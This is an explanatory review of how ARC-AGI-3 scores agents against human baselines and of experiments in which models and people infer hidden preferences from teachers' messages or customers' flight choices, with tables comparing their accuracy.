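| Weights 1, 2, 3 | | | 0.875 | | 0.625 |

A starts slowly and then keeps up with people, while B starts well and struggles at the end. Their plain averages are equal, but A's weighted score is much higher because later levels count for more. ARC Prize weights the levels this way because it regards the first as a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by chance, and the last as the place to demonstrate mastery.

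Adding up all the actions first would also favour A, with 80 against B's 110, but this time because the third level is the longest. The technical report rejects totals for this reason. In one of its games, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so playing level 6 ten percent less efficiently would add more actions than level 1 takes in total.

### The change of baseline

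Accounts of RHAE differ on which human player sets the baseline because ARC Prize changed the rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the launch version, in which the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and no level score could exceed 1. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median player and the cap rose to 1.15 on April 14, 2026.

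ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the baseline from the second-best person's action count to the median person's. On at least one level, a player could not know the shortest route at the start, and an unlucky first choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Because the old baseline was close to the best human run, that bad luck lowered the score sharply. If the second-best person took 8 actions on a level and the median person took 10, a player who took 10 would have scored 0.64 under the old rule and scores 1 under the new one.

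The other reason was that, under the old cap, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100 percent. Suppose A in the example above had completed the third level in 30 actions. A's score would have stayed at 0.875 under the old cap, but it would be 0.95 under the new one because the extra speed makes up for part of the slow start.

ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. Scores from before and after the change are still hard to compare. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that the foundation republished fifteen games on the same day, so a difference in scores may come from the agent, the games or the scoring.

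### Disputed choices

Critics object that an ordinary person would not score 100 percent. The median includes only people who completed the level. In the foundation's data on its public games, all ten participants finished the game r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80. The baseline for the last level of sp80 is therefore the slower of the two finishers' results, and the other ten participants would score zero on that level. ARC Prize accurately describes its baseline as typical *proficient* performance, but shortening this to "the median human" is misleading. The foundation has released 342 human replays of the public games, which anyone can use to calculate what participants would score on the same scale as the models.

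Benchmarks that use the same formula can also have different baselines. *Witness* (2026) uses RHAE for its own puzzles, but its baseline is the average of successful plays by team members who had not seen the rules. A score of 80 percent on *Witness* is therefore relative to a different group of people than 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

Critics complain that squaring the ratio makes models look worse than they are. ARC Prize replies that an unsquared ratio would still give half credit to a player who used twice as many actions as people, and that the score should separate near-human play from blind trial and error. That preference is defensible, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. In a five-level game, an agent scores 6.7 percent if it completes only the first level at human speed, or if it completes all five with about 3.9 times the human number of actions.

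High scores can mislead in a similar way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which the agent typically used 23 percent fewer actions than the baseline on the levels it cleared. The agent scored only 59.4 percent, mainly because it cleared 143 of 183 levels. Anyone reporting RHAE should also give the number of completed levels.

The cap hides how far a player surpasses people. ARC Prize wants it because a shortcut that solves a 20-action level in two actions would otherwise outweigh the rest of the game. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score, ARC Prize had to report separately, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the model had used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the baseline.

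To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a slower solution would earn less than 4 percent for that level. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 also cannot attempt any later level, where it might have done better.

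RHAE does not count thinking time, so a model can compute for hours between two moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose to count actions because they measure how much experience a player needs, reveal brute-force search and apply equally to people and machines. Its leaderboard plots the cost of each run on a separate axis.

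## How close do models come to people when a human teaches both?

In the robot game, human learners earned 44.3 percent of the available points on average, and the best model earned 42.8 percent when a live person taught it. Sumers and colleagues got this result in 2020 without a language model. Their best model combined a ready-made sentiment tool, word lists and two assumptions about how people talk.

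### The game and its teachers

The researchers recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired them into 104 teams of one teacher and one learner. Each person received $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 that depended on the learner's score, which gave teachers a reason to teach well. After a practice level, each pair played ten levels. Each level had 20 objects, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds to steer to one corner with the arrow keys. The learner could collect one or more of the five objects there, so there were 4 × 31 = 124 possible hauls. The teacher then had unlimited time to type messages.

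For one teacher, pink triangles might be worth 1 to 3 points and pink squares 8 to 10. The three colours can be reassigned in six ways and the three shapes in six ways, which makes 36 reward functions. Each spot on a level held the same points for every pair, and only the colours and shapes covering them changed.

The researchers used a text classifier to sort the teachers' messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner has just done ("Keep it up excellent"). Descriptive feedback identifies what is valuable. Imperative feedback is an instruction after the fact ("Top left would have been better"). About 63 percent of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34 percent descriptive and 6 percent imperative, and some contained more than one form. These shares are approximate because the classifier made some mistakes. Imperative feedback was probably rare because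 it is harder to describe the best haul than to name a good colour.

The teachers' shift from descriptions to praise is what education researchers call scaffolding. Not every pair did well. Some learners ignored their teachers, who became frustrated, and some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues kept these pairs in the data, so the human baseline of 44.3 reflects the performance of ordinary online workers, including inattentive ones.

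### From a message to nine weights

Each model has to turn a message, plus a record of what the robot collected, into estimates of the nine feature weights.

The literal model splits the teacher's messages at punctuation marks. It gives each piece a sentiment score, ζ, using VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and multiplies the score by 30. It then determines which weights each piece is about. Praise and criticism are about the objects the robot has just collected, a remark about a corner is about the objects there, and a description is about the colours and shapes it names. The model finds these colours and shapes with handwritten search patterns that allow for synonyms such as "magenta" and "violet".

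The model stores the result as a list of shares, **f**, that add up to 1, and assumes that

ζ = **f** · *w* + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.5. This is Bayesian linear regression: the model looks for weights that explain the sentiment, and it keeps track of how uncertain they are. It starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for every weight, which makes it about 95 percent sure that each one lies between −10 and 10. The first remark then changes each estimate to

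ŵᵢ = ζ × 25fᵢ / (25Σfⱼ² + 0.5).

"I think Yellow is bad" gets a sentiment score of −16. The three yellow shapes each have a share of 1/3, so the squared shares also sum to 1/3. The fraction is 8.33 / 8.83, or about 0.943, so the estimate for each yellow shape drops from 0 to about −15.1.

The model now has a fairly precise estimate of the average yellow weight, but not of the weight for any one yellow shape. The standard deviation of the average falls from 2.9 to 0.7, while that of each single weight falls only from 5 to 4.1. This is reasonable, since the teacher hasn't said which yellow shape is worst.

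Nothing in the game is worth less than −10, so an estimate of −15.1 cannot be right, but it does little harm because the learner only has to rank the hauls. Before each level, the model randomly draws a set of weights from its beliefs and picks the best haul under those weights. Larger estimates may even help, because they make the model follow the teacher's advice more consistently. This is probably why a multiplier as high as 30 worked best of the values the researchers tried.

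Praise is harder to learn from than a description. Suppose a new learner collects two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. Pink squares are 2/3 of the objects collected and yellow circles are 1/3, so the model's estimates rise to 19.7 for pink squares and 9.8 for yellow circles. If yellow circles are bad, their estimate is wrong, and the model needs further messages to correct it.

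The pragmatic model adds two assumptions inspired by Grice. The first is that neutral remarks are positive. Teachers often typed just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good, so the model gives such remarks a sentiment of +15. The second is that teachers mention what matters, so after each update the model makes another, with a sentiment of −30, to all the features that the remark did not concern. These are fixed rules, not a Rational Speech Acts calculation.

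The second rule is clearly wrong for some messages. "Yellow is bad" is no reason to avoid pink or blue, but the rule lowers the estimates for them too. The rule probably helps overall because teachers seldom describe what is bad. In their 2020 conference paper on showing and telling, Sumers and colleagues observed that many teachers named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones later, if at all.

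The third model is a small neural network that learns the whole task from examples. It represents each word as a list of 30 numbers, averages these lists over the message, combines the result with the counts of objects collected, and outputs nine weights. Averaging discards word order, so "pink good, yellow bad" and "yellow good, pink bad" produce the same average.

Most rounds in the human data had positive scores, which could have trained the network to predict that everything is good. The researchers therefore dropped enough positive rounds to balance the negative ones, leaving 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They recreated each round under all 36 reward functions by swapping the colours and shapes in both the message and the record, producing about 14,000 examples. For tests on recorded messages, they used only teachers and reward functions that were not in the network's training data.

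### The scores

For the live test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new people through Prolific, another online service, and had each teach one of the models for ten levels. In a second test, they replayed the human pairs' recorded messages to the models, along with what the human learner had collected each time. In a third, they drew messages at random from the whole collection and had the model play 100 test levels after each one. The table gives the average normalised score over ten lessons.

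| Learner | Live teacher | Number of live pairs | Replayed messages | Randomly drawn messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.3 | 104 | – | – |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 | 47 | 38.2 | 52.5 |
| Network | 35.0 | 55 | 25.3 | 47.6 |
| Literal model | 34.7 | 46 | 30.6 | 40.5 |

The live and replayed averages include the first level, which learners play before receiving any messages, so these averages understate how well people and models played by the end.

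The pragmatic model's lead over the other two models is well established. Across live and replayed lessons combined, it scored an estimated 7.8 points more than the literal model (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and 11.5 points more than the network (3.7 to 19.4). The comparison with people is less certain, because the statistical analysis covered only the three models and Sumers and colleagues report no test of the 1.5-point gap between the pragmatic model and people. Given how wide the intervals between the models are, the true gap could plausibly be several points in either direction. The human pairs and the models' teachers were also recruited through different services.

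All three models did better with a live teacher than with replayed messages. The network gained 9.7 points, the pragmatic model 4.6 and the literal model 4.1. The overall difference between the two conditions was not significant (p = 0.94), but the advantage of live teaching grew significantly as the lessons went on (p = 0.02). A live teacher who sees the robot still collecting yellow objects can warn it again.

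The scores for randomly drawn messages are higher still, but no person took that test, so they don't show that the pragmatic model and the network beat people. The test also measures the learner after one to ten messages, whereas the ten-level game measures it after zero to nine. For a learner whose score rises from about 0 to 50, that difference alone would add five points to the average.

Even so, this can't explain the network's rise from 25.3 with replayed messages to 47.6 with randomly drawn ones. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network is vulnerable to individual teachers' habits. If a teacher has a favourite phrase that the network gets wrong, ten messages from that teacher will repeat the error, while the errors from ten different teachers partly cancel out. The choice of test also affects which model looks better. The network beats the literal model by 7.1 points on randomly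 drawn messages, ties with it in live teaching and loses by 5.3 points on replayed messages. A researcher who tested only on randomly drawn messages would therefore have overestimated how well the network does with a real user.

The researchers found that the network applied praise to the objects the robot had collected and colour words directly to the objects they named, although it was given no information about the three forms of feedback. It failed on descriptions of what is bad, which were rare in its training data. The literal model handles "I think Yellow is bad" because VADER gives the sentence a negative score regardless of how often teachers write it.

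To find out which messages were most useful, the researchers repeated the random draws with one form of feedback at a time. On descriptions alone, the pragmatic model scored 58.2 and the literal model 40.6, so the pragmatic model's two assumptions help most with the messages that matter early in the game. On praise and criticism alone, the network scored highest at 54.3, followed by the pragmatic model at 50.4 and the literal model at 38.7. Imperative feedback was the least useful, with scores of 31.7 for the pragmatic model and 16.7 for the literal one. This is unsurprising, because "Top left would have been better" spreads the credit over all the objects in that corner, both good and bad.

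### How much the near-human score depends on the set-up

Sumers and colleagues showed the running score only to human learners, and it revealed a good deal about the rewards. A learner who collects three pink squares and sees a score of 27 knows roughly what pink squares are worth without reading anything. By the last level, the learner has seen nine such totals, and there are nine weights to find. If the collected objects varied enough, someone with pen and paper could estimate most of the weights. Few people would do this during a game, but just noticing that collecting yellow objects lost points is useful.

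The models had an advantage of their own. Each model calculated the best of the 124 hauls according to its beliefs, while people had eight seconds to plan and steer with arrow keys. Sumers and colleagues measured neither effect, so under equal conditions the gap could be wider than 1.5 points, or the model could be ahead.

The literal and pragmatic models also needed a lot of preparation specific to this game. The researchers supplied the nine features and the search patterns for colours, shapes and corners. They labelled 685 messages from pilot experiments to train the classifier that recognises the form of a remark. They chose the sentiment multiplier, the noise level and the −30 penalty by searching for the values that worked best. For a game with different objects, someone would have to write new patterns and probably repeat the search, whereas a human learner could start playing after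 reading the instructions.

The researchers built the network partly to avoid this dependence on handwritten rules, but with live teachers it scored 7.8 points less than the pragmatic model. The pragmatic model's score of 42.8 is therefore better evidence about the messages than about machine learning. It shows that ordinary people's messages in this game contain enough information for near-human play, and that a few simple rules can extract it if their designer knows beforehand what the teachers will talk about.

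### When words teach people well

The robot game also suits teaching in words, because both players can see and name the same colours and shapes. When Sumers and colleagues hid these features from some of the teachers in *Show or tell?*, words lost their advantage over demonstrations.

The objects in that study are blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each is worth either +1 or −1. Learners had 30 seconds to study each level before playing it for eight seconds. In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, the average score rose from −0.09 on the first level to 3.30 on the tenth.

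The second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, helps explain why complex rules are hard to teach by demonstration. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers taught simply by playing as well as they could. A learner who watches the robot pick up several solid triangles can't tell whether all triangles are good or only the solid ones. When the rule was moderately complex, teachers who gave demonstrations rated the task as easy, but their learners rated it as hard. When teachers used messages, they and their learners agreed that the task was easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if not.

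Teachers who could not see the features wrote more than the others but taught less. They had to refer to particular objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative", and one gave the value of every object on every level. Such remarks resemble the imperative feedback that was least useful to the models in the robot game. A model that relies on colour and shape words would probably do badly with these teachers, perhaps much worse than people, but the study included no models.

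*Show or tell?* has limits as a guide to ordinary teaching. Learners could not ask questions, so pairs had little chance to clear up misunderstandings or agree on new terms. Teachers also could not combine a demonstration with an explanation. For physical skills such as dance or welding, demonstration may well be better.

Simulated learners show a similar but not identical pattern. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), neural networks that developed their own ways of teaching each other learned better from demonstrations on easy tasks and from language on hard ones. Among people who could see the features, language worked at least as well as demonstrations even on the easy rules, perhaps because people already share a language and the networks had to invent one.

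### Language models in related tasks

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used a language model as the learner in the robot game. The near-human result is therefore dated, and current models might do considerably better. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* puts language models in the teacher's role in a related game, but does not test how well they learn. Sumers and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could replay the recorded messages to a current model without recruiting participants. A fair comparison with the human score of 44.3 would also need new live teachers.

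*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which uses a different game. In it, 26 people commented on the route of a simulated agent that was trying to follow a hidden path across a grid with landmarks such as a chair and a clock. After each comment, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, labelled squares as on or off the path, and the agent used these labels to plan its next route. After four comments, 25.5 percent of the agents followed the path exactly. Agents that received the true reward for every square they visited did about as well, at 25.0 percent.

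The researchers compared this method with a sentiment-based method that they credit to Sumers and colleagues. The sentiment-based method never produced a perfect path, but it gives every square on the route the same sentiment score. It corresponds only to the evaluative part of the literal model and leaves out the step that links a remark to the features it names. Its failure therefore does not show that GPT-4o would beat the pragmatic model in the robot game. The experiment also has no human baseline, because people wrote the comments but never played the learner.

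The 25.5 percent figure depended on telling people how to phrase their comments. Without guidance, none of the agents learned the path perfectly. One participant told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although the agent could see neither. This was the reverse of the problem in *Show or tell?*, where the teacher could not see what the learner saw. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave other participants two paragraphs of advice, which asked them to refer to landmarks or to numbered steps of the route. With this advice, the share of correct labels rose by 19.1 percent, to 70.6 percent.

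Language models can also replace the handwritten parts of the literal model without changing most of its mathematics. QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues' system that learns from a driver's words and steering, uses a similar Bayesian update, but a language model matches remarks to features, so nobody has to list synonyms. The literal model assumes the same noise for every remark, whereas in QuickLAP a vague "Stay away!" moves the weights less than "Stay away from the cones".

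Better language models will probably improve these systems further. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.5, the agent's error fell by another 23 percent, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

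## Do preferences inferred from requests predict new choices?

The teachers in the robot game only had to teach, whereas a customer booking a flight mainly wants that flight and reveals wider preferences only incidentally, through requests such as "one stop that is short". Lin and colleagues built FlightPref, a flight-booking game, to test whether a learner can use such requests to choose correctly among new flights.

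### The flight game

Each flight has eight features: its price, number of stops, the length of its longest stop, how long before the customer's meeting it arrives, and one feature for each of four airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest). For each game, the experimenters drew a weight for each feature at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and showed the weights only to the customer. Some customers therefore had unusual preferences, such as one who wrote that "paying more is important".

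In the first round, both players see three flights and the customer types a remark describing the best one. Each of the next five rounds has three new flights. The assistant can book one straight away or ask for another remark, and after a wrong booking the customer describes the right flight. A correct booking earns 25 points, asking for a remark loses 20 and a wrong booking loses 100. Players received $4 for six games, plus 20 cents for every 25 points.

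These point values determine how sure an assistant should be before booking without help. If the chance of being right is *p*, booking without help earns 25*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 125*p* − 100 points on average, which is better than losing 20 points by asking only if *p* is above 0.64. If the assistant can still earn the 25 points after asking, the threshold rises to 0.84.

The players were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a 15-minute trial of the game. Lin and colleagues paired them at random and collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games. They set aside the 91 highest-scoring games to evaluate their models.

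### What "the JetBlue flight" reveals

The model is a pragmatic learner whose picture of the customer has two parts,

S(*u* | *w*, *F*) = α · P_action(*u* | *w*, *F*) + (1 − α) · P_reward(*u* | *w*),

where *u* is the remark, *w* the weights and *F* the three flights on offer. P_action describes a customer who only wants to point out the best flight in *F*. P_reward describes one who talks about the weights themselves, whatever flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues call α the customer's "nearsightedness". It plays a similar role to 1/*H* in the mushroom study, where *H* is the number of choices the advice has to cover.

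To calculate P_action, the model finds the best flight under a given *w* and then determines which remarks would lead a listener to pick that flight. The listener is a neural network built on BERT, an early language model, and trained on remarks paired with the flights they were meant to identify. A second network, trained on remarks paired with weights, supplies P_reward.

A small invented case shows how the parts combine. A customer says "the JetBlue flight", and that flight is the most expensive of the three. Suppose there are only five kinds of customer, all equally likely beforehand. For the four who would want this flight, P_action is 0.25; for the fifth, it is 0. P_reward is 0.30 for the customers who like JetBlue and 0.05 for the others. With α = 0.5, the learner's beliefs become:

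| Kind of customer | JetBlue weight | Price weight | From the flight | From the words | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, prefers cheap | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Likes JetBlue, ignores price | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Likes JetBlue, prefers expensive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Ignores airline, prefers expensive | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ignores airline, prefers cheap | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

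The learner would infer from the flight alone that the customer probably likes high prices, with an average price weight of 0.25. From the words alone, it would infer that the customer probably likes JetBlue, and the average price weight would stay at 0. Using both, the learner is fairly confident that the customer likes JetBlue and leans only slightly towards a liking for high prices, with an average weight of 0.125. It still treats the fourth customer as a plausible possibility, because someone who just wants an expensive flight might use the airline's name to identify it.

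The learner starts from these beliefs when it interprets the next remark. Lin and colleagues weighted the two parts equally throughout (α = 0.5), but whichever part gives a remark the higher probability has more influence on how the learner interprets it.

### Fifty-nine percent

The researchers also ran the model with α = 1 (action only) and α = 0 (reward only) to see what each part contributed. The action-only version represents earlier methods, which infer the action the customer wants and then apply inverse reinforcement learning to it. The table gives held-out accuracy on 1,000 random sets, averaged over all rounds of the evaluation games. It also includes "oracles" that are given the exact values of some of the weights.

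| Learner | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 |
| Oracle, one weight | 43.0 |
| Oracle, two weights | 51.5 |
| Action only | 52.8 |
| Reward only | 57.8 |
| Action and reward | 59.1 |
| Oracle, three weights | 60.2 |
| Oracle, better version each round | 62.9 |
| Oracle, four weights | 64.7 |

Requests therefore predict new choices well above chance. The 12 percent improvement that Lin and colleagues report in their summary is over the action-only version. The full model scores just 1.3 points higher than the reward-only version. Each score has a standard error of about one point, but all versions were tested on the same games, and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level in a paired test.

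Pragmatic reasoning made a bigger difference. Two learners inferred the weights directly from a remark, without considering how likely the customer was to make that remark rather than another. They scored 53.6 and 52.7 percent, four to five points below the reward-only version.

The full model scores close to the oracle with three weights, but this doesn't mean that it has learned three weights. The oracle's weights are chosen at random and may include zeros, whereas customers tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. Knowing the largest weights roughly may help more in predicting choices than knowing three random weights exactly.

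Under the game's scoring, 59.1 percent accuracy is too low for an assistant that always books without asking. If the flights in the game resemble those in the test, it would lose about 26 points per round, more than the 20 points deducted for asking. At 62.9 percent, it would still lose about 21. A model that booked only when confident could do better, but Lin and colleagues did not let their model decide when to ask.

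### Words early, choices later

As remarks accumulated, the full model's lead over the action-only version generally shrank, while its lead over the reward-only version generally grew. Words help most at the start because a customer's first remark often names the strongest preferences. The flight choice that a remark implies is much less specific. There are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible sets of weights, and a choice among three flights can rule out at most two thirds of them on average, leaving about 130,000.

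Customers' later remarks tend to repeat the same strong preferences, so they add less information. Each new choice still gives evidence about all eight weights, including those the customer never mentions. In one real example, a customer's remark gave evidence about price and stops, and the flight it referred to correctly suggested that the customer also liked to arrive well before the meeting. Six choices could in principle narrow the 390,625 possible combinations of weights to about 540, many of which would rank most flights the same way.

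The full model significantly beat the action-only version after any number of remarks, but it significantly beat the reward-only version only after five or more. The evidence for this later advantage is thinner than for the early one, because the evaluation games included fewer than 25 cases with five remarks and fewer than 25 with six.

Wrong guesses about which flight the customer meant also weakened the action part. The customer never clicks on a flight, so the model has to infer the choice from the remark, and its listener was right only 74 percent of the time. A wrong guess then counts as evidence for the wrong weights. When the researchers skipped the rounds with wrong guesses, the full model's lead over the reward-only version after six remarks grew from two points to six. A newer language model would probably identify the flights more reliably, which would make implied choices more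 useful than they were in 2022. Letting customers click on the flight they want would remove the problem.

Which version is more accurate also varies from remark to remark. After "the cheaper the better", the action-only version was 37 percentage points more accurate than the reward-only one. Although the remark sounds like a description of the reward, it covers only price, and the flight it picks out also gives information about the other seven features. The reward-only version was 52 points more accurate after a long remark that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!"

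The oracle that scored 62.9 percent takes advantage of these differences by using whichever of the two simple versions has the higher held-out accuracy in each round, a choice that requires the true weights. Some of its 3.8-point lead over the full model may be due to chance, since picking the better of two imperfect guesses after the fact raises accuracy even when nothing in the remark showed which would be better. The score is best read as an upper limit for a learner that switches between the two versions.

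A real learner would have to decide from the remark alone whether someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" likes JetBlue in general or is only identifying the flight. In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues had some success with a learner that used the type of remark, instruction or description, to infer how far ahead the adviser was thinking. But their advisers picked one or the other from a menu, and many flight requests are both at once.

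*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later combined words and choices in another way. It took 20 of the flight game's reward functions with their remarks, used GPT-4 to mark the features each remark concerned, and treated all other features as irrelevant to that choice. If a customer prefers flight A to flight B and mentions only price, the same preference should hold after the two flights swap airlines, so one comparison yields several training examples. The method also uses judgments of which flight is better on each feature. It needed fewer comparisons to reach an accurate reward function than learning from overall choices alone.

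Assuming that customers don't care about features they leave out is risky in this game, because they often mention only enough to identify a flight. Peng and colleagues limited the risk by swapping only the values that appeared in the comparison at hand, without assuming that the feature never matters. Hwang and colleagues use a softer version of the same idea for their robot arm, keeping apparently irrelevant details but penalising the learned reward function for changing when those details change. Their method outperformed earlier ways of combining demonstrations with language by up to 15 percent, with up to 4.7 times less data.

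### How did the human assistants do?

People played the flight game hundreds of times, but they have no score for the table above because human assistants chose from one new set of flights at a time, the next one in the game. Testing each of them on 1,000 sets was impractical. If the sets are of the same kind, the 1,000-set test is on average as hard as a single choice among three flights, although Lin and colleagues describe it as significantly harder. A learner with a held-out accuracy of 59.1 percent has a 59.1 percent chance of choosing correctly on one more random set, and the other 999 sets only make the measurement more precise.

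Many single bookings by people could therefore have produced a comparable average. But the assistants could ask for help when unsure, and the researchers do not report how often bookings made without help were right.

The size of the dataset can be used to estimate how often the assistants booked the right flight without help. A round has no remark only when this happens. If all 813 games ran for six rounds with at most one remark per round, 2,310 rounds had no remark, which is 57 percent of the rounds after the first. If the assistants had been required to book every time, some of their extra guesses would also have been right, so their accuracy on new flights would have been higher than 57 percent. The estimate is rough because some games may have ended early.

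This figure does not show whether people or the model did better. The model's 59.1 percent comes from only the 91 best games. People also had information that the model lacked. An assistant who booked the right flight unaided learned which of three more flights the customer preferred, whereas the model learned only from rounds with remarks. The model had an advantage too, because its designers built in the fact that every weight was equally likely to be positive or negative. A human assistant may have expected customers to like cheap flights with few stops, but the weights were random, so customers often did not.

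### Testing on the most successful games

Lin and colleagues chose the 91 highest-scoring games because the players communicated most effectively in them. This is reasonable, since a remark that no person could use is a poor test of a model. But these games are the most successful 11 percent, and the model might do worse with an ordinary customer. This selection probably also favours easy reward functions, such as one with a single strong preference that a customer can state in a few words.

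Some of these games may be in the evaluation set by luck. If all pairs communicated equally well and had a 57 percent chance of booking correctly without help in each later round, about 48 of the 813 games would still have no mistakes and no requests for help. That is more than half the size of the evaluation set. The scoring also rewards caution, because one wrong booking cancels four correct ones. A few of the evaluation games had five or six remarks, so their assistants almost certainly had help.

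The selection makes the test harder in one respect, because a perfect game contains only one remark and the model has to infer all eight weights from it. The other 722 games, which supplied the training data, also include more of the confused exchanges. The selection could therefore raise or lower the model's score overall.

Any human baseline calculated from these 91 games would be too high, because the researchers selected them for human success. A fair comparison would need games chosen at random and a model that was not trained on them. Because the remarks are public, this would not require recruiting new customers, although the human assistants would still have to book a flight in every round.

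More recent work on flight booking has often left out the customer's words. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which flights have four features and the assistant sees which flight the customer prefers after each of five rounds. The assistant only has to infer weights from choices, without working out which flight a remark refers to.

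## Do language models learn a user's preferences as well as people do?

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had eight language models and 720 people play the assistant in a version of the flight game without the customer's remarks. By the final round, people picked the right flight 47 percent of the time and the models between 37 and 58 percent. A program that reasons optimally about the customer's choices reached 81 percent.

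### Choices in place of remarks

The user in this version is a program whose preferences never change. It opens with a fixed message asking the assistant to work out those preferences. In each of the game's five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and recommends one. The user replies that the recommendation is correct, or that it is incorrect and another flight is better.

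These replies are in English, but they contain no more information than a click on the preferred flight, because the user never gives a reason. The experiment therefore tests inverse reinforcement learning. A model that does badly in it might still do well at inferring preferences from a remark like "the JetBlue flight".

The hidden weights take the same five values as in the original game, but there are only four features. Excluding the user who cares about none of them, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. Equal numbers of users prefer high prices and low prices.

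The optimal program, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out those who would have chosen differently. Suppose the three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest. The program rules out the 250 users who like high prices, leaving 250 who like low prices and 124 who don't care about price. The average price weight falls from 0 to about −0.5. In the next round, the program recommends the flight that scores best under the average weights. In most sets, the flights differ in several features at once, so a single choice is usually harder to interpret.

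After every round, the researchers measured the models' held-out accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights. They ran this test in a side branch of the conversation and gave no feedback, so it could not affect later rounds.

### Scores before special training

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Six belong to the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The label "9B" means that a model has 9 billion parameters.

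| Learner | First round (%) | Final round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

People improved significantly over the five rounds (p = 0.002), and only Llama 3 70B gained more than they did. Five of the eight models gained three points or less. More evidence didn't help Gemma 2 9B, which was still at 37 percent after 30 rounds.

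The human scores are not strictly comparable with the others. People answered only one set of flights in each round and then saw the user's choice, so their fifth answer drew on four choices, while the models' final test came after five. However, the eight-point human gain may include what people learned from the user's first choice, which the models' first-round scores already include.

The human average is also less precise than 720 participants might suggest. Fifteen people served each of 48 simulated users, apparently with the same flights each time, so the final score may depend on as few as 48 sets of flights. The human average's two-point gap from Qwen 2.5 32B and four-point gap from Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore mean little. Qiu and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed an easy extra round at the end, whereas the human baseline in the robot game included inattentive pairs.

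A second measurement uses the same test for people and models. After each round, people rated the user's preference for each feature on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers treated these ratings as feature weights and calculated which flights they implied the user would choose in new sets, then did the same with the models' ratings. In the final round, people scored 45 percent, Gemma 2 9B 48, Llama 3 8B 47, Qwen 2.5 7B 34, GPT-4.1 Mini 50 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 57. People's lead of about ten points over the small Gemma and Llama models disappears on this measurement, though people's scores may be slightly low because they had to choose one rating per feature while the models could spread their probability over all five.

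Those models seem to have inferred more about the user than they used in their recommendations. In one test, the researchers told Gemma 2 9B in words what the Bayesian Assistant had concluded about the user. The model's recommendations were still right only 38 percent of the time, although recommendations based on the ratings it gave would have been right 62 percent of the time. It had trouble with the arithmetic needed to apply known preferences to three flights, a skill that most tests of reward inference take for granted.

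In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. They showed seven models up to 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then asked them to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models were again from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so current models may not have the same weakness.

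Ordinary assumptions about travellers probably held back both people and models. Qiu and colleagues observed that people with little evidence tended to pick the cheapest flight, although only a third did so in one of the three published examples. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the same tendency in untrained language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's stated predictions before the first round fit that description, but Gemma 2 9B mostly predicted that the user would have no preference, except for fewer stops. Only the Bayesian Assistant starts with the correct assumption that users in this game are as likely to prefer high prices as low ones.

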